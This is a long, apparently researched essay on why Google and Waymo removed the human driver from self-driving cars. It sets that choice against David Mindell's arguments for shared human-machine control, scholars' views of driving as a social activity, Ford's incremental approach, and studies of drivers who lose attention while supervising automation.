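The case for removing the driver rested on what automation does to the person supervising it. In 2014, most carmakers were adding systems that kept the driver involved in the steering. Urmson granted that this was the smaller technical step, but he thought it ran into problems of attention and fading skill. On this view, improving the automation can make the driver a worse backup. As the system gets better, it needs the driver less often, so the driver gets less practice and has less reason to watch the road. The driver is still needed for the situations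 the system can't manage, which tend to be hard.

Google tried the technology with its own staff, who, according to Urmson, trusted it more than they should have. He called this "the problem of debugging the human". In 2014 he told reporters that the team could spend its time on that problem or take "a bigger step forward" to a car that drove itself completely.

Google's testing relied on people watching the car attentively, which Urmson thought customers would not do. During the reporter's half-hour ride in 2014, the safety driver, Brian Torcellini, took over twice, once when the car hesitated at a row of traffic cones and once to brake for a truck that had cut in. Torcellini thought the car would probably have stopped for the truck anyway. Google recruited its safety drivers for their discipline, trained them for at least a month and tested them regularly. So people can supervise a self-driving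 car if they are selected, trained and paid to do it. Urmson's argument is much more persuasive for the people it concerns, ordinary owners on their way to work.

Removing the steering wheel also doesn't make the hard cases any easier. Popular Science listed some that Google's car could not reliably handle in 2014, including roads nobody had recently mapped and roads with worn markings. If no one aboard can drive, the car has to refuse such a trip or stop on the way. The engineers gave up an unreliable backup, the human driver, and accepted a smaller operating domain. That tradeoff is reasonable for a city taxi but poor for someone who lives down an unmapped track.

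### People who cannot drive

The mobility argument for removing the driver does not depend on crash statistics. At levels 1 to 3, somebody in the driver's seat must be able to drive, so even a very good car at these levels would not let a blind person, or someone who has given up a licence because of age, travel alone. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in what Dolgov described as the first fully autonomous ride on public streets by a member of the public.

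Urmson added that life expectancy drops sharply when people lose the ability to drive, citing a study of older adults. He may have relied too heavily on the study, because people often stop driving when their health is already failing, but his basic point doesn't depend on it.

A human taxi driver can take a blind passenger across town, but a driverless car could do it for a lower fare, with no driver to pay, and without the passenger relying on a stranger's help. The lower fare is a prediction. On independence, Waymo's chief safety officer describes the company's service as reliable, consistent and independent for blind riders in Peña (2026), *Written Testimony*, a statement to a U.S. Senate committee.

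### Cars that travel empty

*Toward Robotic Cars* (Thrun, 2010) makes the case for shared cars. Americans use their cars for less than 4 percent of the cars' lifetime, or about an hour a day. Thrun imagined ordering a car at the click of a button, getting out at the destination and letting it drive off to its next customer. Nobody would need to look for parking, and cities could use the space for something else. The car would have to drive between customers with nobody in it, so supervised automation would not be enough.

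Google's leadership held the same view. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, called roads and parking lots "a huge tax on the land" in a New Yorker interview excerpted in Viewpoint Vancouver's *Recommended reading* (2013). Larry Burns, a former General Motors research chief whom Google paid as a consultant, told The Atlantic Cities that shared driverless fleets could become a viable business with just 10 percent of city trips.

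If private cars are in use 4 percent of the time, one shared car could in theory replace 25 of them. But people do not spread their trips evenly over day and night, so a shared fleet has to be large enough for the morning rush. Urmson expected shared fleets to reduce congestion, but empty trips add traffic, and the number of cars on the move could easily rise even if fewer were parked.

A shared car can make many trips a day. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Waymo's Dolgov put the company's fleet at about 3,000 cars and half a million rides a week, or roughly 24 rides per car per day. These figures don't measure whether riders have given up their own cars.

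### How far the race shaped the choice

DARPA banned drivers from the 2007 race, and a few years later Google designed a car without a steering wheel, with many of the same engineers. The race may have given them the idea, and there is some evidence for this. Dolgov has called the Urban Challenge "a light bulb moment that really got me hooked". Google was one of the sponsors that Thrun thanked for supporting Stanford's cars. In Jalopnik's *Google Founder Disguised Himself During A Driverless Car Race*, Thrun recalled that Larry Page, one of Google's two founders, came to the 2005 race in a hat and sunglasses so that people would leave him alone.

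General Motors had exhibited an automated highway at the World's Fair in 1939. Larry Page told a Google meeting in 2009 that automated cars had been one of three subjects he considered for his doctorate at Stanford, before his adviser steered him towards web search (Weintraub (2011), *Larry Page almost skipped web search for automated cars*). Sebastian Thrun said in a talk that his own commitment came from the death of his best friend in a car crash when he was 18 (Los Angeles Times (2011), *Google's Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun*). Thrun and Levandowski had been mapping American roads for Google when they proposed self-driving cars as the next step, according to an article excerpted on dotat.at.

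Three years after the race, two of its veterans still saw a possible role for human drivers. In October 2010, Urmson told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute that it was too early to know whether Google's work would lead to a car that drove itself completely or to something more modest, such as a system that helped drivers avoid crashes. In a 2010 article, Thrun looked forward to driverless taxis eventually, but he expected cars to take over the driving on highways first and called for research on how to combine human and robotic control.

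By Thrun's account, Page was the one who wanted to take the driver out. At first the team spent more time on highways than on city streets, and Thrun leaned towards working with a carmaker to build the best highway driving system in the world, then moving gradually to full autonomy. Page told him he wanted "an end-to-end robotaxi system". Manufacturers offered to license the technology, but Thrun turned them down with the support of both founders. He told this story in 2026 to make a point about ambition, so he may have tidied it up, but it fits what he had published in 2010. It is also compatible with Urmson's explanation, since Page set the goal and the staff trial gave the engineers a practical reason to drop the alternative.

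Commercial motives are easiest to see at Uber. Davies (2021) writes in *Why Travis Kalanick got Uber into the self-driving car game* that Kalanick, the chief executive, feared a competitor with no drivers to pay could undercut the company and put it out of business. Uber looked for engineers with the same kind of experience as Google's, who had built cars for the DARPA races, and in February 2015 about forty staff left Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineering centre to join it.

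The race therefore explains who built Google's car, and how, much better than it explains why the car had no place for a driver. It may still have subtly influenced that choice. The race's engineers had spent years building cars that could get out of trouble on their own, and had never had to design a way for a person to take over. When the staff trial went badly, they already knew how to work on full autonomy. This is a guess about their thinking, and neither Urmson nor Thrun has put it that way.

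### The position in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov now states the choice more starkly than Urmson or Thrun did in 2010. "Either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't," he said in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025), dismissing the rest as nuance. On Cheeky Pint, he described driver assistance and full autonomy as two different problems and thought it "deceptive" to place them on one scale of difficulty.

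Dolgov's reason is technical. A team can now take an off-the-shelf AI model, train it to turn camera images into a path for the car, and have it drive well in normal conditions. That may be enough for a product if a person is watching. If nobody is, the car must also handle events so rare that engineers have to simulate them, and the engineers need a second system to judge how well the car responded. Dolgov cited the rule of thumb that each extra nine of reliability, say from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes ten times as much work. He said that going from a supervised car to a driverless one takes "a qualitative jump", but he did not claim that nobody could do it.

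Waymo still insists on lidar, as its engineers have since the race. Its software head, Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot fully make up for poor sensing. Axios took the remark as aimed at Tesla, which relies on cameras.

Peña repeated three of the four older arguments to the Senate committee in February 2026, omitting the argument that a human driver is not ready to take over. He said the project began in order to prevent crashes caused by human error, and named impairment, distraction and speeding. He spoke of older and disabled people who cannot get a licence, and expected shared fleets to reach the most riders soonest. He also asked Congress to drop the requirement for steering wheels and pedals in vehicles designed to drive themselves. Twelve years after Google unveiled its prototype, Waymo was still carrying passengers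 in Jaguars that had steering wheels but no one in the driver's seat.

Dolgov does not expect shared fleets to serve everyone. In places with too few trips to justify keeping a taxi nearby, he thinks people may own cars with Waymo's system. Such a car would still benefit people who cannot drive, but it would be parked most of the time, like other privately owned cars.

Urmson left Google and now runs Aurora, which makes driverless trucks. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and a plan for over 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. The company hopes to improve safety and "restructure the economics" of freight. Driverless cars could carry people who have no licence and free up parking space in cities, but neither benefit applies to freight, so the case for removing the driver from trucks depends on safety and cost.

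## The case for keeping people in control

Urmson took out the steering wheel because he thought a person and a self-driving car made an unreliable pair. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, thinks engineers should be working on that pair. He made the case in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, published in October 2015, and in a talk at Google that autumn.

Mindell does not oppose automation. He had worked on undersea robots for 25 years, flew planes and helped build autonomous aircraft. He told the audience at Google that cars should have lidar, machine vision and path planning, and that a driver should be free to text or relax in a traffic jam, but not to sleep in the back. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, he said he was arguing from 40 years of examples rather than first principles, so his case depends on how closely those examples resemble driving.

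### Three myths

Mindell rejects what he calls the myth of linear progress, the belief that machines pass naturally from direct human operation to remote control and then to autonomy. His example is *Wired for War*, in which the political scientist Peter Singer wrote that policymakers and the technology itself were pushing people out of the loop. Mindell sees no evidence that technology pushes people out by itself. People choose how to develop it, and in the cases he describes they often chose closer human involvement.

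Human factors researchers have found that a machine rarely takes over a person's job one for one. The belief that it does is called the myth of replacement. Automation usually makes the task more complex, and it often adds work or shifts it to somebody else.

Finally, the myth of full autonomy is the belief that robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell argues that such a machine would be useless, because somebody has to want something from it, send it out and use what it brings back. He calls this the "wrapper of human control". He therefore thinks asking whether a vehicle is manned or unmanned is less useful than asking where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when.

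Mindell is right about full autonomy, in the sense of independence from all human direction, but his point does little to weaken the case for the driverless car. A level 4 taxi takes its destination from a passenger and its software from engineers, and calling it driverless does not deny this. Mindell's history counts against such a car only if it shows that the people involved must include someone at the controls.

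### Spacecraft, submarines and aircraft

The Apollo engineers first imagined a spacecraft with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. Soviet spacecraft of the period had less advanced, analog computers, yet they were highly automated and left the crew little discretion. NASA's digital computer was so ambitious that it took 60 percent of America's output of integrated circuits for a couple of years. NASA used it to give the astronauts finer control.

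According to Mindell, Neil Armstrong avoided a crater on the Moon by switching the computer from a highly automated targeting mode to a semi-automated one, though the popular story is that he switched it off at the last minute and landed by hand. He controlled the craft's attitude with his right hand and set the rate of descent with a switch at his left, while the software carried out both commands. Mindell considers this the clearest proof that the most automated machine need not be the most advanced, because the better computer had made the spacecraft less automated.

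In the late 1980s, Mindell and his colleagues at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution were convinced that ocean research would move from crewed submarines to remotely operated robots and then to autonomous ones. Instead, the three kinds of vehicle grew more alike. Engineers gave the autonomous robots acoustic links to the ship, and some newer vehicles switch between remote and autonomous operation. Alvin, the institution's three-person submarine, now runs software first written for autonomous vehicles.

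James Kinsey, a younger engineer there, had hoped to build robots that would follow faint traces in the water down to hot springs on the sea floor. He came to think this was too much to expect of them. The tasks were poorly defined, the surroundings kept changing, and the robot lacked the context to interpret what it found. If it suddenly turned south-west, people on the ship couldn't tell whether it had malfunctioned or decided to turn.

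Some airlines have backed away from automatic landing, which Mindell describes as brittle and stressful for the crew. They prefer a display that projects guidance over the pilot's view of the runway, so the pilot lands the same way in any weather. Mindell told MIT News that people were the "glue" in commercial aviation, because pilots constantly make small corrections and catch other people's mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

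Mindell's military example is the Predator drone. The Air Force moved the crew far from the battlefield but still needed them to fly the aircraft. They may watch one farmhouse for hours, and he reports that they suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as the Air Force's airplane pilots. A Predator would have counted as unmanned under the goal Congress set in 2000, even though its crew are deeply involved in what it does.

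These cases are good evidence against the myth of linear progress, but weaker evidence that safety required a person at the controls. According to MIT News, the astronauts' feedback helped to keep them in charge of the Moon landings, and shuttle pilots never used their automatic landing system. Pilots with that much influence may keep a task that a machine could perform. Mindell also chose his cases from extreme environments, where vehicles are few and missions vary. Kinsey's objection applies much less to a taxi fleet, which has one well-defined job and drives the same mapped streets every day.

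### The perfect five

Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, devised a ten-point scale for how a person and a computer share a decision. In its usual version, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The SAE scale covers the whole job of driving, whereas Sheridan's can rate each decision separately, such as when to brake and which route to take.

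Mindell wants engineers to aim for the "perfect five", automation that a person understands and trusts, and can turn up or down as the situation changes. He considers this harder to build than full autonomy, and more valuable. He uses the number loosely. Sheridan's level 5, taken literally, would not work for steering, since no driver could approve every small correction.

At Google he asked the audience to picture autonomy as an irregular cloud spread over a neighbourhood. The car might keep its own lane or join a fast convoy inside the cloud, but the driver would have to do more outside it, perhaps far from a phone mast or with ice over the sensors. Control would change each time the car crossed the cloud's edge, and some of those changes would be takeovers.

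An audience member asked how pilots could stay aware of the situation when an autopilot might suddenly hand them the aircraft. Mindell called the 2009 Air France crash the classic example. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the automation disengaged, leaving the crew to fly by hand. One pilot pulled the stick back while the other pushed it forward. Mindell agreed that the pilots' manual skills had faded, but he also blamed the design. The software could have held the plane steady for quite a while without the airspeed readings, giving the crew time to work out what had happened.

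Mindell and Urmson noticed the same weakness but drew opposite conclusions. Hathaway's 2016 review of Mindell's book, also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*, reports that Mindell suspected Google dropped the steering wheel because people's attention and skills were so hard to manage. He thought the company had exchanged difficult but probably solvable problems for ones it might never solve. The problem of sharing control may well be solvable, but improving the handover for two trained pilots at high altitude does not yet solve it for a commuter.

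Mindell argued for the perfect five, but he also criticised the supervised automation then on sale. Tesla had just released early features of Autopilot, its system for steering and speed control, and he objected to testing unfinished software on customers at highway speed. He would also let drivers text, and while they did so his ideal car would have to work at level 3 or above.

### From the cockpit to the driver's seat

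Airline pilots train for years, practise for emergencies and usually have a colleague beside them. They also tend to have more time to react. Mindell told the Google audience that on a long flight he could mostly sit with his arms crossed and watch, but in a car he was tense because something might run out in front of him at any moment. He took this as a reason to relieve drivers of some of the work. It is an equally good reason to doubt that drivers can serve as a backup, since a person can do less in a second or two than in several minutes.

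Aviation's warnings about automation apply to cars better than its remedies do. Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who runs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, studies how designers can avoid accidents when they introduce automation. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, she described pilots' confusion about whether they or the computer are in control, and said many people died in the 1980s and 1990s before the aviation industry learned its lessons.

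Mindell helped to build an autonomous cargo helicopter for the Office of Naval Research, which required that a marine on the ground who was not a pilot could learn to work with it in 15 minutes. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan were horrified by the idea of a ten-ton aircraft choosing its own landing place. So the engineers organised the software around a few simple, predictable states, and let the marine tell the helicopter to abort, circle, go away or choose another spot. The helicopter performed well in a 2014 contest.

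The marine had real authority over the helicopter but never had to fly it. A passenger can have the same kind of authority over a driverless car. Urmson and Mindell were closer on this limited kind of control than their slogans suggest. In 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)*, Urmson said that riders "shouldn't have to have any training" and should be able to give a destination, change their minds and get out. Mindell found it hard to imagine an autonomous car without a red stop button or some other way to intervene. Google's 2014 prototype had a stop button.

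Other questions at Google were about whether Mindell's argument would last. One man said he could no longer drive a manual car two years after moving to the United States, and asked whether drivers would forget the basics as automation spread. Mindell answered that people had adapted to antilock brakes, and that automatic cars still let drivers select a low gear. This does not really answer the worry, because the driver of an automatic never suddenly has to use a clutch. Asked whether the perfect five would still hold in 20 years, Mindell replied that 50 years of evidence supported it but that he could be wrong.

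Few replies were published. In *Missing Engagement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, himself sceptical of rapid automation, wrote that he had looked through dozens of reviews in the book's first 75 days. He had found no thoughtful answer from anyone who expected automation to move fast, though his readers then supplied some.

One reader commenting on Overcoming Bias pointed out that removing the pilot takes little off the cost of a flight, while a driverless car would be enormously valuable to people who cannot drive. Another argued that airliners keep pilots because their automation has no safe way to fail. A car can often stop, though stopping in a live lane is hardly safe either. A third imagined a man who insists that complex systems cannot be automated while he waits for a traffic light to change. The joke is fair, because traffic lights took over a job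 that people once did. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021), a study of road rules, describes how they replaced police officers at junctions. South Africans call them "robots".

Readers also objected to Mindell's remark on the podcast EconTalk that Google's approach required it to solve the problem perfectly or not at all. They thought this was the wrong standard, because human drivers are far from perfect and a driverless car that still caused some deaths could be a great improvement. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads.

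Mindell made a stronger argument when he asked IEEE Spectrum who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. In 2015 Google was still testing with safety drivers. He also noticed a gap in the argument from human error. Crash records include drivers' mistakes, but nobody counts the times when drivers work out what to do at a broken traffic light or make room for someone else's mistake, which a driverless car also has to do.

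### Whether the designer is in control

Mindell told the Google audience a story from his book about one of the DARPA Grand Challenge cars. People had to set all 1,300 parameters in its configuration file by hand. He wanted to know how many a modern car had. He saw every setting as a judgement somebody had made in advance, and he thought people ought to know who made it and why.

Boss had nobody aboard, but it acted throughout on decisions people had made beforehand, such as how long to wait before taking a greater risk.

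Another questioner asked whether a car should refuse a dangerous command, such as a sudden swerve by a startled driver. Mindell said engineers had faced the same question with Apollo and with Airbus airliners. A computer that overrules the driver shifts the judgement from someone on the spot to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". He granted that the group would be rested and have time to deliberate and more combined brainpower, but the driver, even a tired or foolish one, might see something the group had not foreseen.

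Designers have influence and responsibility, but they are not in the control loop. When Boss waited at a stop line as if a car that had already left were still ahead, it was following its engineers' instructions, and none of them could correct it. If Mindell counts such instructions as human control, then a Waymo with an empty driver's seat is also under human control, and his history is no argument against it. Otherwise, he has to show that a person who can step in makes the journey safer. His examples come from machines with trained operators, so they don't show whether this is true for ordinary drivers.

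Mindell also makes an argument about authority that doesn't depend on who drives better. On a trip to the grocery store, speed, fuel economy and safety often conflict. Somebody must choose between them, and Mindell thinks it might as well be the person in the car as "somebody behind closed doors". This is persuasive for fuel economy, but a driver who values speed over safety endangers other people, who can't change the car's settings.

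### The forecast of 2015

Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would find niche uses in places such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for the elderly, where conditions are well controlled and change little. Elsewhere, he thought people would still want someone there to reduce the risk. He also doubted that the public would accept handing over the driving to a "big, opaque corporation", as he put it in MIT News.

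The forecast was wrong about where the cars would operate and, so far, about the public. Waymo gave rides in ten cities in March 2026, according to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, and its weekly total of nearly 500,000 rides was about double what The Michigan Engineer had reported nine months earlier. These rides took place on city streets, which are very different from campus paths and are shared with people who do not work for the operator.

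Some of his reasoning has held up better than his forecast. Waymo's cars still work only within an operating domain that the company has chosen and mapped, and in 2026 the podcast Smart Driving Cars reported that Waymo had paused service in four cities because of heavy rain and flooded roads. The company's remote staff also fit his idea that there are always people somewhere in the system. But in 2015 he wanted people in the vehicle, so the remote staff do not make that part of his prediction correct.

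By 2020 Mindell had changed his emphasis. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) expected driverless cars to remain in limited regions and climates for at least another decade, and to spread region by region. John Leonard had helped lead MIT's team at Victorville. The three called Waymo's driverless service in Chandler, Arizona, a "notable achievement" but thought extending it to places with worse weather might take a long time. They wrote that the question was where, as well as when, the technology would be available and profitable.

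At that time Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, and 5 to 10 percent of them, or between 50 and 200, had no backup driver. The number of driverless rides has since grown by a factor of at least 2,500, probably faster than the three expected. But ten cities are still a limited set of regions, and the decade their forecast covers runs until 2030. The revised forecast is much easier to defend than the one about Disney World.

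The 2020 paper repeats, in a milder form, Mindell's earlier view that finding the best mix of human and machine was a more meaningful problem than leaping immediately to full autonomy. It also gives a commercial reason for slow change. Pilotless aircraft took more than seven decades to find their niches, partly because they had to compete with piloted aircraft that benefited from the same inventions. Driverless cars likewise have to compete with human-driven cars that keep getting better at avoiding crashes. In an article listed in MIT STS's *Related News from STS*, Mindell gave another reason to welcome delay, separate from the question of whether people or machines drive better. If driverless cars had arrived by 2018, as Elon Musk and others had predicted, millions of taxi, delivery, truck and bus drivers might have lost their jobs.

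### Driving as a dealing among people

Mindell is mostly concerned with the person in the vehicle. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, and Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, pay more attention to the people outside it. They see driving as something people do with one another, under rules they can dispute and change, so an engineer who sets out to replace the driver has left out part of what driving involves.

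Tennant, Stilgoe and their co-authors describe four layers of rules on the road: the laws of physics, which limit what drivers can do; the law, which sets what they must do; official advice on what they should do; and custom, which governs what they actually do. The layers often conflict. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but British drivers regularly flash them to let someone else go first. In a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, 88 percent agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

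Norton's history shows why such rules are worth arguing about. The car changed the rules of the street for everyone, including people who never drove. Pedestrians once had as much right to American streets as anyone else. As cars multiplied in the 1920s, pedestrians gave way because they had little choice, and motoring interests then used the new habit as evidence that pedestrians did not belong in the street. The American Automobile Association had schools teach children the new rules, and people who crossed as they always had were called "jaywalkers".

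Stilgoe expects driverless cars to do the same. He writes in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the change is "not merely a matter of replacing a human driver with a computer". In 2015, he reports, a Volvo executive took the mayor of Los Angeles for a ride in a prototype. When the car lost track of the lane markings, the executive told the mayor, "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" He was joking, but his remark made the city responsible for the car's failure. One engineer who spoke to Tennant and colleagues went further and asked why the law should not change to follow his company's rules if those rules were good.

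Stilgoe argues in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that machine learning needs tightly defined tasks, so engineers divide driving into parts they can treat as solvable. DARPA also defined the task tightly in 2007, but it did so because it had to judge a race. The teams did not have to ask whether the rules suited other people using the streets. Tennant and colleagues complain that the races have since become an "origin story" for driverless cars, overshadowing a longer history. As Stilgoe notes, engineers assumed from the 1950s until the end of the century that self-driving cars would need intelligent highways, which would have made the public cost obvious from the start.

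Norton's *Autonorama* (2021) argues, according to Island Press's catalogue entry, that the promise of driverless cars distracts people from better ways to get around and makes them more dependent on cars. Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars* (2023) summarizes the pattern Norton sees, in which the car industry has long answered complaints about deaths and congestion by promising that innovation would soon fix them. His argument doesn't support Mindell's, because a car with an attentive driver and excellent automation takes up as much road as a driverless one.

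Engineers can reply that a car can take part in the social life of the street without understanding all of it, as long as it behaves in ways other people can deal with. Engineers can write down much of what that requires. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, has published a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It defines what makes a situation dangerous, such as when another car cuts in, what caused the danger, and how the car should respond. People can inspect a written rule more easily than a human driver's habits, and a company can correct it in every car at once.

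The present customs are not always worth preserving. Tennant and colleagues themselves cite research that drivers are less likely to yield to pedestrians from some racial groups, and that in some places drivers of expensive cars yield less often. Engineers could program a driverless car to yield to everybody, so automation would not necessarily make every informal custom between road users worse.

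The reply leaves open who writes the rules. Mobileye says its model can be tuned to local laws and customs, but Tennant and colleagues find little room for adjustment. They also see a conflict in letting the model help assign blame, since a human driver who departed from its definitions might be held responsible for a crash with a car that had followed them. Stilgoe accepts that driverless cars, if handled carefully, could save thousands of lives and help disabled people travel. He wants the public to have a say in the rules before companies write them into code, and a city could insist on that without requiring human drivers.

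## The case for adding automation step by step, and whether people can supervise it

Engineers at Ford, Honeywell and the parts maker Delphi entered the Intelligent Vehicle Systems truck, which DARPA removed from the 2007 race after it froze at a junction. Their aim was to improve ordinary cars. They thought the driver would stay and the car would take on more of the work as the technology became more reliable.

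### What Ford's engineers took from the race

McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) set out this view in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, the team's report on the race. Two of them had volunteered for DARPA in 2004, inspecting robots and riding in chase vehicles, and came away convinced that the same problems were holding back both robots and car safety systems.

They expected cars to inform the driver first, then help with dull tasks, then warn of hazards, and finally take control when the driver clearly could not avoid a crash. Antilock brakes would lead to collision warnings and then to cars that braked by themselves. Cruise control would start to maintain a gap to the car ahead, handle stop-and-go traffic and eventually recognise stop signs and traffic lights. The last item on their list was full autonomous control.

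That list combines two different arrangements. Automatic emergency braking acts only after the driver has failed to brake, so it serves as a backup. When a car steers and controls its own speed for an hour, the driver becomes the backup. McBride and colleagues treat both as steps on the same path, but a person who drives well with automatic emergency braking may be bad at supervising a car that drives itself.

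They also estimated how far the robots of 2007 were from replacing a driver. If failures happen at random, the chance of covering *x* miles without one is

P = e^(−αx)

where α is the average number of failures per mile. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, which the team took to be 60 miles long, so α was about 0.010. The 2005 desert race, which five of 23 vehicles finished over 132 miles, gives 0.012. Both figures mean roughly one failure every 100 miles, which was also the engineers' impression from long test runs of their own truck. American drivers, by comparison, averaged 1.1 million miles between injuries and 69 million between deaths. McBride and colleagues concluded that people were about four orders of magnitude better at avoiding minor accidents and perhaps six at avoiding fatal ones.

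The engineers called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it exaggerates the gap. It counts a robot that stopped and never restarted as a failure, whereas the figures for human drivers count people hurt. Their own truck hurt nobody. At a stop sign, its software mistook either the hump of the road ahead or a rain gutter for a curb. Normally it would have relaxed its rule about curbs after 90 seconds, but the team had made the timer ten times longer while working on another problem and forgotten to change it back. When the engineers reached the truck, the planner already had a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out. Even allowing for that exaggeration, the gap is large enough that the calculation could be well off without changing the conclusion. McBride and colleagues correctly rejected forecasts that self-driving cars would be in production by model year 2015.

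The truck's brakes exposed a difficulty with the step-by-step approach, which is that engineers who remove the driver have to find every part that depended on one. The team had adapted a production antilock brake module, which its makers had designed for intermittent use. It could not hold the truck still for more than about ten minutes. During qualifying, after seven hours in the sun, the module overheated and stopped applying the brakes. The truck rolled across a street onto a lawn, and DARPA's pause command had no effect. In an ordinary car, the driver's foot holds the brake at a red light, so nobody had needed the module to do it.

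McBride and colleagues also expected buyers to adopt automation slowly. Seat belts were about 70 years old before carmakers offered them as an option, and most Americans ignored them until states began passing laws in the 1980s. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had reached about 15 percent acceptance in Japan and parts of Europe but 4 percent in the United States. Adding features gradually gives people time to get used to them, though familiarity is also a drawback when the driver is supposed to keep watching.

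### Supervised automation on sale

By 2014, automation had reached the next step, with cars that could steer and control their speed at the same time. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) lists such systems from seven makers, including BMW, Mercedes and Volvo. The driver had to watch the road, touch the wheel now and then, or both. A sensor checked for a hand by measuring the twist on the steering wheel, but it could not detect where the driver was looking.

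Tesla has taken supervised automation furthest. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) follows a route on city streets and highways, but the owner must watch and remains responsible, so it is a level 2 system despite the name. Tesla expects to improve the software until nobody needs to supervise it. In June 2025 the company opened a taxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides there with no employee aboard. Customers on those rides, unlike owners using the supervised system, have no duty to notice mistakes.

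Ford has stayed closer to the path its engineers described in 2008. Its BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways the company has approved, while a camera checks that they are facing the road. Drivers still have to supervise, so BlueCruise is also level 2.

Adding automation step by step lets carmakers sell each improvement as soon as it is useful. Because a person handles what the automation cannot, the car can also travel far beyond the cities that a company like Waymo has mapped. Both advantages depend on the person noticing when something goes wrong.

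### Watching a system that rarely fails

A car that made a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles would be a hundred times more reliable than the robots of 2007. The average American drives 15,000 miles a year, according to McBride and colleagues, and would have to catch one mistake about every eight months. Supervising the car would be boring, because hundreds of trips would pass in which watching made no difference. Yet the car would be much too unreliable to drive alone. If every uncaught mistake injured somebody, it would cause injuries about 110 times as often as human drivers do.

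In *Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems*, Llaneras, Salinger and Green (2013) studied drivers on a test track using a system that steered and kept its distance reliably but left them responsible for the rest of the driving. The system did not monitor the drivers or restrict what they did. De Winter and colleagues report that, of 12 drivers, ten reached into a rear compartment, eight ate, and six texted or e-mailed. With only adaptive cruise control, one or two of 12 did such things.

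The drives with automated steering lasted 1.5 to 2 hours, about twice as long as the others, which gave people more time to misbehave. The extra time is unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), the drivers who could hand over both steering and speed looked away from the road about 33 percent of the time. But the group was small, the test track had no ordinary traffic, and Llaneras and colleagues acknowledged that the experimenter in the passenger seat may have affected how people behaved.

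De Winter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a review of many experiments. In 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at an average of 43.5 percent of the scale when driving manually, 38.6 percent with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 percent when the car also steered. In 12 studies that gave people tasks on a screen, they completed 12 percent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161 percent more when the car also steered. Automating the steering makes the larger difference because a person who steers has to look up every few seconds. The review included systems designed to let people look away, so these figures do not show how people behave under strict orders to watch.

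Telling people to stay alert does not always work either. In a Japanese study that the review describes, researchers warned 30 people that an automated car's steering might fail, then had them ride in it on a test track. Eight of them fell asleep. When the wheel turned by itself at low speed, the median driver responded in about a second, but some took more than five seconds, especially after an hour of riding.

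Drivers cope much better when they are warned in good time. In one simulator experiment, the automation failed two seconds before a bend and sounded an alarm as it did so, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road. In another, inattentive drivers who had five or seven seconds' warning of a stationary object avoided it, although those with five seconds checked their mirrors less and were more likely to brake. De Winter and colleagues also found that people relieved of steering could notice more of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were motivated or told to look. People can therefore still pay attention when the car is automated, but they no longer need to do so to drive, and many find something else to do.

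Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) notes that the same is true of the field in general. The sessions that de Winter and colleagues analysed for workload lasted an hour on average, far too short to show what happens after months of ownership.

### Google's trial with its own staff

Google's engineers tried supervised automation on real commutes before they gave it up. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial, which began in autumn 2012. Google employees from outside the project volunteered to drive a Lexus to the freeway, merge, settle into one lane and then switch on the system. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew there were cameras in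 the car.

The footage, which the company released in 2017, showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at 56 mph, according to The Truth About Cars' *Is Human Involvement a Liability When It Comes to Autonomous Driving?* (2017). John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, called the findings "pretty scary" and said people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A driver who looks up from a phone has to work out where the other cars are and what they are doing before deciding how to respond. According to Business Insider, Krafcik later said that Google had shut the project down after an employee fell asleep at around 55 mph.

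*Robot cars can't count on people* (Arkansas Online, 2017) reports that, according to two former engineers, the cameras had caught employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of a window and kissing. A Waymo spokesman disputed their account but said one employee had rummaged in the back seat for a laptop.

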